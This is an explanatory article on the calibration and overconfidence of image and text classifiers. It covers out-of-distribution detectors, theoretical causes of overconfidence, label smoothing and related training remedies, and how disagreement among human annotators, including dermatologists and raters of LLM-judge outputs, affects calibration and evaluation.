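A detector with an AUROC of 0.88 can still have a high miss rate. *AOE* (2026) reports the softmax detector's FPR95 on the two CIFAR collections. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, 48% of near out-of-class inputs and 32% of far ones passed as familiar. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, 55% of near inputs and 59% of far ones did.

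Many newer detectors keep the trained network and change only the score. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large values inside the network before computing the logits. With the full ImageNet, this raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.937 on far inputs, but only from 0.760 to 0.774 on near inputs. With CIFAR-10 and the 200-class ImageNet, ReAct was slightly worse than softmax on near inputs.

Other detectors use distance instead of probabilities. Just before computing the logits, a network reduces each picture to a list of numbers called its features. One detector measures how far a picture's features are from those of the most similar training pictures. Another, the Mahalanobis score, measures the distance to the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Li and colleagues found that distance and softmax scores each did better on some networks and datasets,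 and that adding the two didn't reliably improve on either.

How well a detector works also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, using 56 versions of a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best throughout. Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original recipe. Beyond that, it got slightly worse as accuracy rose, although the correlation was very weak (−0.08). ReAct was among the detectors that lost the most under the more accurate recipes, while distance-based scores were fairly stable. ReAct's large gain over softmax in *OpenOOD v1.5* came from a network with the original level of accuracy, so it may not carry over to networks trained with newer recipes.

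Large pretrained networks do better, but they still let many unlisted inputs through. Li and colleagues tested the softmax detector on 14 networks with three sets of unlisted pictures, and the average FPR95 was 66.5%. The largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a huge collection of internet pictures, was well below a standard 50-layer ResNet:

| Unlisted pictures | ResNet, softmax | DINOv2, softmax | DINOv2, largest logit |
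|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet objects (near) | 77% | 56% | 45% |
| Textures (far) | 66% | 48% | 34% |

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Because CLIP can compare a picture with any text, a detector can check whether the picture fits descriptions of things outside the class list better than it fits the class names. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the method had an AUROC of 0.967 and an FPR95 of 18% on textures. On NINCO, a near OOD set, it had an AUROC of 0.842 and an FPR95 of 61%, so it still accepted about six in ten of the near inputs as familiar.

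Pretrained networks may owe some of their advantage to having already trained on objects outside the classifier's listed classes. Li and colleagues saw a jump in AUROC for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, which was also the source of their near-OOD images. The advantage is still useful in practice, because a camera whose network has trained on jaguars under some other label is better at noticing one. But the result is weaker evidence of how pretrained networks handle objects that are rare online.

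Good benchmark results may not carry over to specialised uses. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors which do well on CIFAR and ImageNet get worse when all the training data comes from one narrow field, such as medical scans or factory inspection. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that several existing detectors work better on some datasets than on others, and reports that its own method isn't the best on every dataset.

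### Unsure of the label, or unfamiliar with the input?

Li and colleagues think that better scores cannot solve the problem, because detectors measure the wrong quantity. A softmax probability indicates which listed label fits best, not whether the input belongs to any of the listed classes. A distance score measures whether a picture's features are unusual, but an animal from outside those classes can have ordinary features.

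Four pictures from the Big Five camera show the difference (the confidences are invented):

| Picture | Is the label clear? | Is the animal listed? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard in daylight | Yes | Yes | 0.98 |
| Lion or leopard in tall grass at dusk | No | Yes | 0.55 |
| Jaguar | Yes, "leopard" fits best | No | 0.96 |
| Giraffe | No | No | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.6 correctly flags the giraffe but wrongly passes the jaguar and flags the cat in the grass. Flagging the jaguar requires a threshold above 0.96, which also flags the cat in the grass, so no threshold gets both pictures right. Temperature scaling or any other adjustment to the scores can help with these two pictures only if it reverses their order.

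Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores had almost the same distribution as for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Similarly, for a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, every score based on the logits did about as well as guessing at separating pictures of striped textures from ImageNet images.

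They also tested some of the usual remedies, including averaging over many plausible versions of a network. This captures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce. But as they added more pictures of the familiar classes, this uncertainty shrank and detection of unfamiliar pictures got worse. The added pictures reduced uncertainty about the boundary between airplanes, dogs and trucks, which has no bearing on whether a new picture shows any of them.

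Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over its classes when it is shown pictures that belong to none of them. This improved detection of such pictures in most of the tests. However, it cut accuracy by over 10% on pictures that did belong to the network's classes but were altered or came from a different source.

Li and colleagues are clearly right that label uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities, but this doesn't settle how often the difference matters. If the two were unrelated, the softmax detector would have an AUROC of 0.5, and on the standard benchmarks it has between 0.76 and 0.91. The two usually go together, but not reliably enough to trust the detector on any single picture.

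In one experiment, they trained a simple linear classifier on the networks' features, using examples of both the familiar and the unlisted pictures. No real detector has this advantage, so the result gives a rough ceiling for distance scores. With the largest DINOv2, the ceiling on the near OOD pictures was a little below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might have done better. Existing detectors scored well below the ceiling, so the features contained most of the information needed, but the detectors weren't using it.

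A detector's designers don't know in advance which features will reveal inputs that belong to none of the network's classes. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best revealed one set of such pictures, detection of that set improved, but detection of other sets got worse. A detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about what these inputs will be like.

### Ordinary mistakes are easier to catch

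Softmax confidence is better at catching wrong labels on inputs that do belong to one of the network's classes. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to separate a network's correct answers from its mistakes, the AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues' objection has little force here because uncertainty about the label is the right thing to measure for this purpose. A network that gives similar probabilities to lion and leopard is more likely to pick the wrong one.

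*VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that many detectors that beat softmax at recognizing inputs that belong to none of a network's classes are worse than softmax at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar inputs.

The value of that trade depends on how often unlisted inputs appear. Suppose a camera takes 1,000 pictures of listed animals and mislabels 50, and also takes 10 pictures of unlisted animals, which it necessarily mislabels. Suppose also that softmax catches 60% of the ordinary mistakes and 40% of the unlisted animals, while a specialised detector catches 40% and 80%, with equally many false alarms. Softmax then catches 30 + 4 = 34 wrong labels, and the specialised detector catches 20 + 8 = 28. With 100 unlisted animals instead of 10, softmax catches 70 and the specialised detector catches 100.

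A system can combine several scores. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats both kinds of failure together and describes an existing method, SIRC, that does this to filter out unreliable predictions. A combined score could flag both the cat in the grass and the jaguar, but only if one of the component scores detects the jaguar. None of them will if the network's features for a jaguar match those for a leopard.

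## Why do networks become overconfident?

Networks become overconfident largely because the usual training penalty keeps falling as their scores grow, even after they label every training example correctly. Many network designs also become almost certain about inputs far enough from the training data, however they were trained. Both effects have mathematical proofs, but these assume conditions that real networks and pictures only partly meet.

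### A penalty that never reaches zero

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the penalty −log(probability of the correct label), which people also use to fit a temperature. The training labels are usually one-hot, giving probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class, even for a blurry picture.

With two classes, the penalty depends only on m, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the other one. If the network picks the wrong label, m is negative. The probability of the correct label is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), so:

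penalty = log(1 + exp(−m))

slope of the penalty = −1 / (1 + exp(m)) = −(1 − p)

| m | Probability of correct label | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 |

The label is correct once m is above zero. But the slope of the loss is negative at every m, so training keeps pushing m up, although more and more weakly.

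Training data are linearly separable if a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the input values, can label every example correctly. Once the classifier does so, doubling all its weights doubles every m, which lowers every penalty without changing any predicted label. Doubling the weights again lowers the penalties further, so no finite set of weights is best.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where training goes in this case. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step that lowers the penalty. They proved that after t steps the weights are

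w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

Here ŵ is the fixed set of weights whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that late training mostly increases the size of the weights and only slowly turns their direction. The direction determines the labels, so increasing the size makes the classifier more confident without changing them.

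Soudry and colleagues scale ŵ so that the training examples closest to the boundary have an m of 1. Ignoring the remainder, those examples have m = log t after t steps, which gives a confidence of 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. That does no harm if the labels are right. But a new picture that falls on the wrong side of the boundary, half as far from it as those examples, has an m of −0.5 log t, so confidence in the wrong label rises from 0.91 after 100 steps to 0.99 after 10,000.

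They saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 for far longer than usual:

| Passes through the training data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Error on training pictures | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Error on held-out pictures | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Average penalty on held-out pictures | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

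The network made fewer mistakes on held-out pictures, yet its average penalty more than doubled. If the mistakes account for nearly all of that penalty, the average penalty per mistake rose from about 4 to about 13, which corresponds to the probability of the correct label falling from around 0.015 to around 0.000002. These figures come from a single network, and the theorem covers only linear classifiers and a few special cases of deep ones, such as networks in which only one layer is trained.

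### Memorising noisy labels

A confidence near one is right if the classes never overlap, but it is overconfident when the true label is uncertain. For example, a camera might take many dusk pictures that each have a 0.7 chance of showing a leopard. A network with enough weights can memorise which training pictures showed leopards, and cross-entropy then pushes its probabilities on them towards 0 or 1 rather than the correct 0.7.

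Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analysed a linear version of this problem, in which the labels are partly random but the classifier has more adjustable weights than training examples, so it can still fit every label. They defined calibration error as the average squared difference between the classifier's probability and the true one, which is known in this setting. They proved that with unlimited training, this error stays above a fixed positive amount and the average penalty on new data grows without limit. If training stops at the right moment, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

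The right moment to stop training depends on the true weights, which nobody has in practice. People usually watch the penalty on held-out data and stop when it starts to rise. For Soudry and colleagues' network, that rule would have led to more errors. Of the stages in the table, the penalty was lowest after 50 passes, when the network got 12.4% of held-out pictures wrong, compared with the 8.9% it later reached.

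Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain this conflict by splitting the penalty into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how poorly the network tells the classes apart. They show that the two generally reach their lowest points at different times in training, so stopping at the lowest total is a compromise. They suggest stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the confidence afterwards. That makes sense if a good correction is available, which depends on the later data being similar, as the results on corrupted pictures showed.

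### Almost certain, far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks that use ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem doesn't depend on cross-entropy or noisy labels.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within a region, the same ReLUs output zero for every input, and the rest of the network is just additions and multiplications by fixed weights. So the logits in each region follow a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + b, where V has one row of weights and b has one constant for each class.

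The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. Under this condition, multiplying almost any input x by larger and larger numbers drives the softmax probability of one class towards 1. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it everywhere it matters.

The proof starts from the fact that the scaled inputs lie on a straight line running outward from zero. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the line stays in a single one, where each class's logit changes at a constant rate. Two classes with identical rows would have the same rate and could share the probability forever, but if the rows differ, a tie for the fastest rate happens only in a negligible set of directions. In all other directions, one class's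 logit eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so softmax assigns that class nearly all the probability.

Suppose there are two classes, and at distance a the logit of one exceeds the other's by 2a − 1. The probability of the class with the lead is 1 / (1 + exp(−(2a − 1))), which is 0.73 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 3 and 0.99999999 at a = 10. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the lead, which only moves the point where confidence reaches 0.993 from a = 3 to a = 5.5. Larger weights increase the lead. If longer training doubled it everywhere, the probability at a = 1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.88.

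Radial basis function networks do not behave this way. They score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Hein and colleagues also proved that these networks return nearly equal probabilities for all classes when the input is far from every example.

### Real pictures are never infinitely far away

Pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so no valid picture reaches the theorem's limit, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They tested how much this matters by multiplying the pixel values in pictures of random noise until each network's confidence reached 0.999. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

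Most of these inputs were no longer valid pictures, so every out-of-range value was moved back to the nearest allowed one. At least 98.7% of the repaired pictures still received a confidence above 0.95. With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, which makes a nearly white picture with darker specks. A network can therefore assign very high confidence to a valid picture that shows no object, although a wildlife camera will rarely take such a picture.

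In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency on more realistic inputs. They compared each network's output with the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would give the lowest training penalty if the network ignored its input. For a network trained with cross-entropy, this is the share of each class in the training data. For a Big Five classifier trained on equally many pictures of each animal, it would be 0.2 for every species.

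They used eight image and text datasets, with test inputs such as corrupted photographs, sketches and product reviews from new customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the best constant guess. One test was biased towards this result because they kept only the new customers' reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks are usually less confident on their mistakes. They describe no such filter for the other datasets.

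One explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly to combinations of features that are common in the training data and weakly to others. When researchers rotated digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the signal shrank in the later layers. Most of what remained came from the biases, which are constants that a layer adds regardless of the input. Setting the signal in a late layer to zero produced an output close to the best constant guess.

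The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Suppose the lead is again 2a − 1, but a is now the strength of the signal that reaches the last layer, and the formula holds down to zero. Multiplying a picture's pixel values by ten strengthens the signal, so confidence rises, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Replacing the picture with an unfamiliar one of ordinary brightness can weaken the signal instead. At a = 0, the lead is −1 and the class has a probability of 0.27, which is the best constant guess if 27% of the training pictures belong to that class.

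There are exceptions to the drift. When Kang and colleagues made small changes to digits, calculated to fool a network, the signal became stronger than for ordinary digits. The evolved patterns that fooled AlexNet may work similarly, since a search for high confidence would favour pictures that produce a strong signal. A network that estimated people's ages also moved further from the constant guess as speckled noise covered the faces. It predicted higher ages, perhaps because the speckles resembled wrinkles.

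The drift can also stop far short of the constant guess. On photographs of scenes, the confidence of Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network stayed far above 0.1, the constant guess for ten equally common classes. Kang and colleagues mostly tested unfamiliar versions of listed classes, so their results are better evidence about a sketch of a leopard, which is a listed class, than about a jaguar, which is not. If a jaguar produces the same features as a leopard, the signal may not weaken at all.

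### Softer labels

Label smoothing removes the incentive for ever-larger scores by changing the training labels. With n classes and a smoothing amount s, the label becomes

smoothed label = (1 − s) × one-hot label + s / n

For a leopard in the Big Five data and s = 0.1, this gives 0.92 for leopard and 0.02 for each other species. The penalty is now lowest when the network returns those probabilities. This happens when the leopard logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.92 / 0.02) = 3.8, and a larger gap raises the penalty.

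Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024, about as much as temperature scaling did. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7%, and it hardly changed on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. By contrast, *h-calibration* (2025), which proposes a rival method for use after training, argues that remedies applied during training reduce accuracy.

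Smoothing can also make a large network less useful for training a smaller one. People often train a small network to copy a larger one's probabilities, because those probabilities show which wrong classes a picture resembles. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing removes much of this information. In a test on handwritten digits, replacing another training technique with smoothing lowered the large network's error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised its small copy's error from 0.74% to 0.91%.

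Label smoothing does more harm in a system that passes its least confident cases to a person. Xia, Laurent and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) that it made networks worse at assigning lower confidence to their mistakes than to their correct answers. When they allowed at most 1% of the accepted answers on ImageNet to be wrong, the smoothed networks could classify almost no pictures.

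Label smoothing pushes the top logit down harder when the predicted label is more likely to be right. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, the extra push is s × (chance that the label is right − 1/n), where s is the smoothing strength and n is the number of classes. With s = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, it is 0.095 for a label with a 95% chance of being right but only 0.050 for one with a 50% chance. If the network started out equally confident in both labels, it would lose more confidence in the more reliable one.

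In another test, Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects and accepted only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, about 9,100. Of these, 168 were wrong with one-hot labels, 470 with s = 0.1, and 905 with s = 0.3. A smoothed network can thus have a low ECE even though its confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. Dividing the logits by their overall size before ranking the answers reversed much of the harm from smoothing.

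Mixup blends the pictures as well as the labels of two training examples. A blend of 70% of a leopard picture and 30% of a lion picture gets the label 0.7 leopard and 0.3 lion. This trains the network to return intermediate probabilities, at least on blends. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that mixup, too, can make it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Both techniques are common in recent ImageNet training, often together. They may be part of the reason why some newer networks are underconfident.

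### Training on pictures of nothing

Smoothing and mixup give a network no examples of objects outside its list of classes. Outlier exposure provides them through a second penalty during training, but it needs a collection of suitable pictures, and Li and colleagues found that it can reduce accuracy.

Hein and colleagues used noise instead, which doesn't require anyone to guess what unlisted objects the network will meet. In their adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), the computer first searches around each noise picture, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3, for the version with the highest confidence. It then trains the network to be unsure about that version. These are the average confidences of their CIFAR-10 networks:

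| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Plain noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on plain noise fixed the network's response to noise, but small changes to the noise could easily undo the fix. ACET solved both problems, and its error rate on CIFAR-10 was no worse than with ordinary training (8.4% against 8.9%). Its main drawback is the extra computation, since the search takes 40 steps for each noise picture. Neither method helped with the objects in CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training pictures than noise does. The theorem also still applies to ACET, which raised the median multiplier needed for 0.999 confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and left it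 at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

Kang and colleagues used the drift towards a constant guess instead of trying to prevent overconfidence directly. They trained a network to predict the reward for each action: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always choosing the same label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average rewards will abstain. On CIFAR-10 pictures with increasing noise, this network abstained more and more often. An ordinary classifier with the same option almost never did, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data. Kang and colleagues expect the best existing abstention methods to do at least as well. Their own method also requires someone to decide before training how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

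## What happens when experts disagree about the right answer?

When people disagree about a label, most datasets record only the majority's choice. A network trained on such labels learns to assign high confidence even where people are split, and the usual calibration test counts that confidence as correct.

Suppose ten rangers label a picture taken at dusk, and seven say leopard while three say lion. Majority voting labels the picture "leopard", the same label given to a picture of a leopard in full daylight. If the rangers split the same way over a hundred similar pictures, all hundred are labelled "leopard". A network trained on these labels can become overconfident about such pictures without memorising any of them, because the labels don't record the votes for lion.

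Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, rewards opposite behaviour depending on which labels it uses:

| Network's probability for leopard | Penalty on the voted label | Average penalty over the ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

Suppose a network assigns 0.99 to the voted label for each of the hundred pictures. It is right every time by those labels, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.01. But a randomly chosen ranger would agree with it 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.29 when measured against individual rangers' answers.

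### Datasets that keep the votes

Researchers need the individual votes to measure this kind of overconfidence. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 votes on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per picture.

Researchers trained eight designs of convolutional network twice, once on the share of people's votes each label received and once on ordinary one-hot labels. The networks trained on votes were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. They were also more accurate, scoring 84.5% rather than 83.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures and 51.4% rather than 49.4% on less familiar ones, such as gazelles that counted as deer. Unlike label smoothing, which softens every picture's label by the same amount, training on votes softens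 a label only where people disagreed.

ChaosNLI does the same for text. In its main task, people read a context and a statement, then judge whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 such pairs from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI, and for each of 1,532 examples of a related task.

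In one pair, the context describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither". In another, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose "definitely correct", which became the official label, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither".

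Nie and colleagues picked SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. After relabeling, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Those changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full sets the pairs came from.

The language models of the time were right on about 90% of the examples with the most agreement and about 50% of those with the least. The second figure is weak evidence about the models, since the majority label on a nearly even split is close to a coin toss. The mismatch between the models' probabilities and the votes is more informative. On the MNLI pairs, none of the nine models came closer to the votes than a program that gave each of the three answers a probability of one third.

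### A temperature fitted to the wrong target

Temperature scaling normally uses voted labels too. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao and colleagues tested what happens when the votes behind those labels are split. They computed ECE against the voted label and against labels drawn at random in proportion to the votes, averaging the second result over 100 draws.

They began with an artificial dataset of three clusters of points. Every point in the left cluster belongs to class A and every point in the right cluster to class C. In the middle cluster, annotators choose B 70% of the time and C 30%, so majority voting labels the whole cluster B. They trained a small network on the voted labels and fitted a temperature to voted labels too. The best temperature was 0.62, which raises confidence. ECE fell from 0.0325 to 0.0111 when measured against the voted labels, but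 rose from 0.0626 to 0.0964 when measured against the annotators' distribution. Two other standard corrections had almost the same effect.

The dusk pictures show why the bias has this direction. Suppose the leopard logit is 2 above the lion logit on all hundred of them, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Measured against the voted label, the penalty is 0.127 at T = 1 and 0.018 at T = 0.5, and it keeps falling as T gets smaller. Measured against the votes themselves, the penalty is lowest at a confidence of 0.70, which requires a logit gap of 0.85 and therefore T = 2 / 0.85 = 2.4. With voted labels, these pictures lower the fitted temperature when they should raise it. Only pictures on which the network's label differs from the voted one raise it, and the fitted temperature is a compromise between the two groups.

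Tao and colleagues prove that the compromise is too low whenever the network's confidence on the disputed pictures already exceeds the majority's share of the votes. They then measured the size of the error on four datasets, with two networks each. All the figures below are ECE against the annotators' distribution:

| Data and network | No correction | Temperature, voted labels | Temperature, all votes | Dirichlet, all votes |
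|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10H, Vision Transformer | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 0.278 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 0.360 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin), EfficientNet | 0.259 | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| ISIC 2019, Vision Transformer | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.063 |
| DermaMNIST (skin), ResNet | 0.346 | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
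| DermaMNIST, Vision Transformer | 0.376 | 0.247 | 0.033 | 0.032 |

Ordinary temperature scaling lowered ECE in every row, so the artificial example, where it did harm, is not typical. On these datasets, it corrected in the right direction but not by enough. For the CIFAR-10H ResNet, fitting to the labels chosen by vote gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the votes themselves gave 3.18.

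The last column uses Dirichlet calibration, which mixes the logits using a full table of fitted weights. When fitted to all the votes, it gave an ECE 55% to 87% lower than ordinary temperature scaling. This gain came mainly from using all the votes rather than from the method's flexibility. A single temperature fitted to the votes achieved most of the gain, and when Tao and colleagues fitted the full table to voted labels instead, it did slightly worse than ordinary temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases.

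Fitting to one randomly chosen vote per example gave nearly the same ECE as fitting to the full set of votes, within 0.006 in all eight cases. This works because, over many dusk pictures, about 70% of single votes will be for leopard and 30% for lion, which is enough to fit one number. If only the winning labels were kept, one can soften them by the network's own average doubt. This lowered ECE by 77% in the best case but by only 9% in the worst, where the network's doubt poorly predicted how much annotators disagreed.

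The skin results deserve less weight because no dermatologist cast those votes. Neither dataset has labels from several readers for each image, so Tao and colleagues simulated nine annotators for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. For ISIC 2019, they used a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, set to match a published rate of agreement. A simulated annotator has the same 73% chance of labeling any melanoma correctly, whether the case is obvious or borderline. Real dermatologists probably disagree mostly on borderline cases, which might be harder to correct. Both ends of the 55% to 87% range come from the simulated data. On the real votes in CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, the reduction was 71% to 84%.

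### Skin conditions that dermatologists dispute

Dermatologists often disagree. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), each dermatologist listed up to three possible conditions per case, in order of confidence. On 620 cases, two separate panels of three dermatologists agreed on the leading diagnosis 71% of the time, and two individual dermatologists agreed 58% of the time.

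Stutz, Webster and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish between one dermatologist's uncertainty about a case and disagreement among several dermatologists. Standard evaluation merges their lists of possible conditions into one fixed answer. The researchers instead inferred many plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions in each case, scored the classifier against each set and averaged the scores. They found that the right answer was significantly uncertain for much of their dataset, and that the standard method severely overestimated how well classifiers did.

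A simpler method weights each condition by the inverse of its rank. If a dermatologist lists melanoma first and a harmless mole second, the weights are 1 and 1/2, or 0.67 and 0.33 after scaling to add up to one. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, used dermatology labels to test prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the right one with a chosen frequency. They tuned the sets on voted labels to include the right one 72% of the time, but the sets fell short by 10% on average when judged against the experts' annotations.

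Disagreement also makes it harder to tell whether a classifier is as good as a doctor. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, sorted cases by how far a panel of three dermatologists agreed. They then counted how often the reference diagnosis was among the top three answers from a classifier or from a dermatologist. These are the results for the larger of their two datasets:

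| Panel | Share of cases | Classifier | Dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 29.5% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Two of three agreed | 29.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All three differed | 40.7% | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The classifier appears to match dermatologists on the disputed cases. It may really do so, but uncertainty in the reference diagnoses could also explain the result. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that where the reference answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If the reference diagnosis is partly arbitrary, real differences in skill barely affect the score. The first row is therefore the better comparison, and the dermatologists were clearly ahead there.

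The choice of experts also affects what a classifier learns. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, a 2024 study, trained a tool twice to find visual patterns of a common skin cancer, using a different set of expert labels each time. The two versions found the same patterns in only 55.5% of test images.

When there is no agreed right answer, researchers can still compare a classifier with experts by scoring both the same way. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses cases that three dermatologists reviewed. It leaves out one dermatologist at a time and scores both that person and the AI models against the other two. This can show whether a model agrees with dermatologists as often as they agree with each other, but not whether any of them is right.

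### Forced choices when people rate AI answers

Developers often use a language model, called a judge, to rate other models' answers, for instance as toxic or not toxic. They usually check the judge against human raters by making everyone pick exactly one option. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this method can favour the wrong judge.

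Suppose human raters consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable answers for each of 100 comments, but pick "not toxic" 80% of the time when forced to choose. Judge A also considers both answers reasonable, but always picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B considers only "not toxic" reasonable. Judge A agrees with the human ratings 20% of the time and judge B 80%, so B looks better even though A shares the raters' view of the comments. If everyone could instead select all the answers they found reasonable, a selection Guerdan and colleagues call a response set, A would match the raters and B would not.

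Collecting more forced ratings doesn't solve this. A result of 70% "toxic" could come from 70 raters who accept only that answer and 30 who accept only the other, or from 100 raters who accept both and lean towards "toxic". An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced ratings reveal the response sets only if each possible set has its own option, such as a "maybe" for raters who accept both.

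Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges selected using forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though the usual gap may be much smaller. In the earlier version's toxicity test, the dataset had only forced ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what percentage of raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched the raters' decisions when they assumed 20% or less, but Mistral Small did when they assumed 30% or more.

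### Careless votes and real ambiguity

Some disagreement is error. A worker paid by the task may click without reading, and a doctor may not know a rare condition. If 8% of votes are errors, a network fitted to the votes will assign a confidence of 0.92 to easy pictures that it always gets right, so it will be underconfident.

Researchers can't filter out careless participants by how often they disagree with others, because that would also remove the disagreement they want to study. Instead, they test participants on examples with obvious answers. Peterson and colleagues showed each participant an obvious picture after every 20 trials and dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on them. Nie and colleagues collected examples on which more than 95% of 50 people agreed. For SNLI and MNLI, they used five of these as an entry test, which 40% of applicants failed. They also mixed others, unannounced,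 into the real task and stopped anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75% from continuing.

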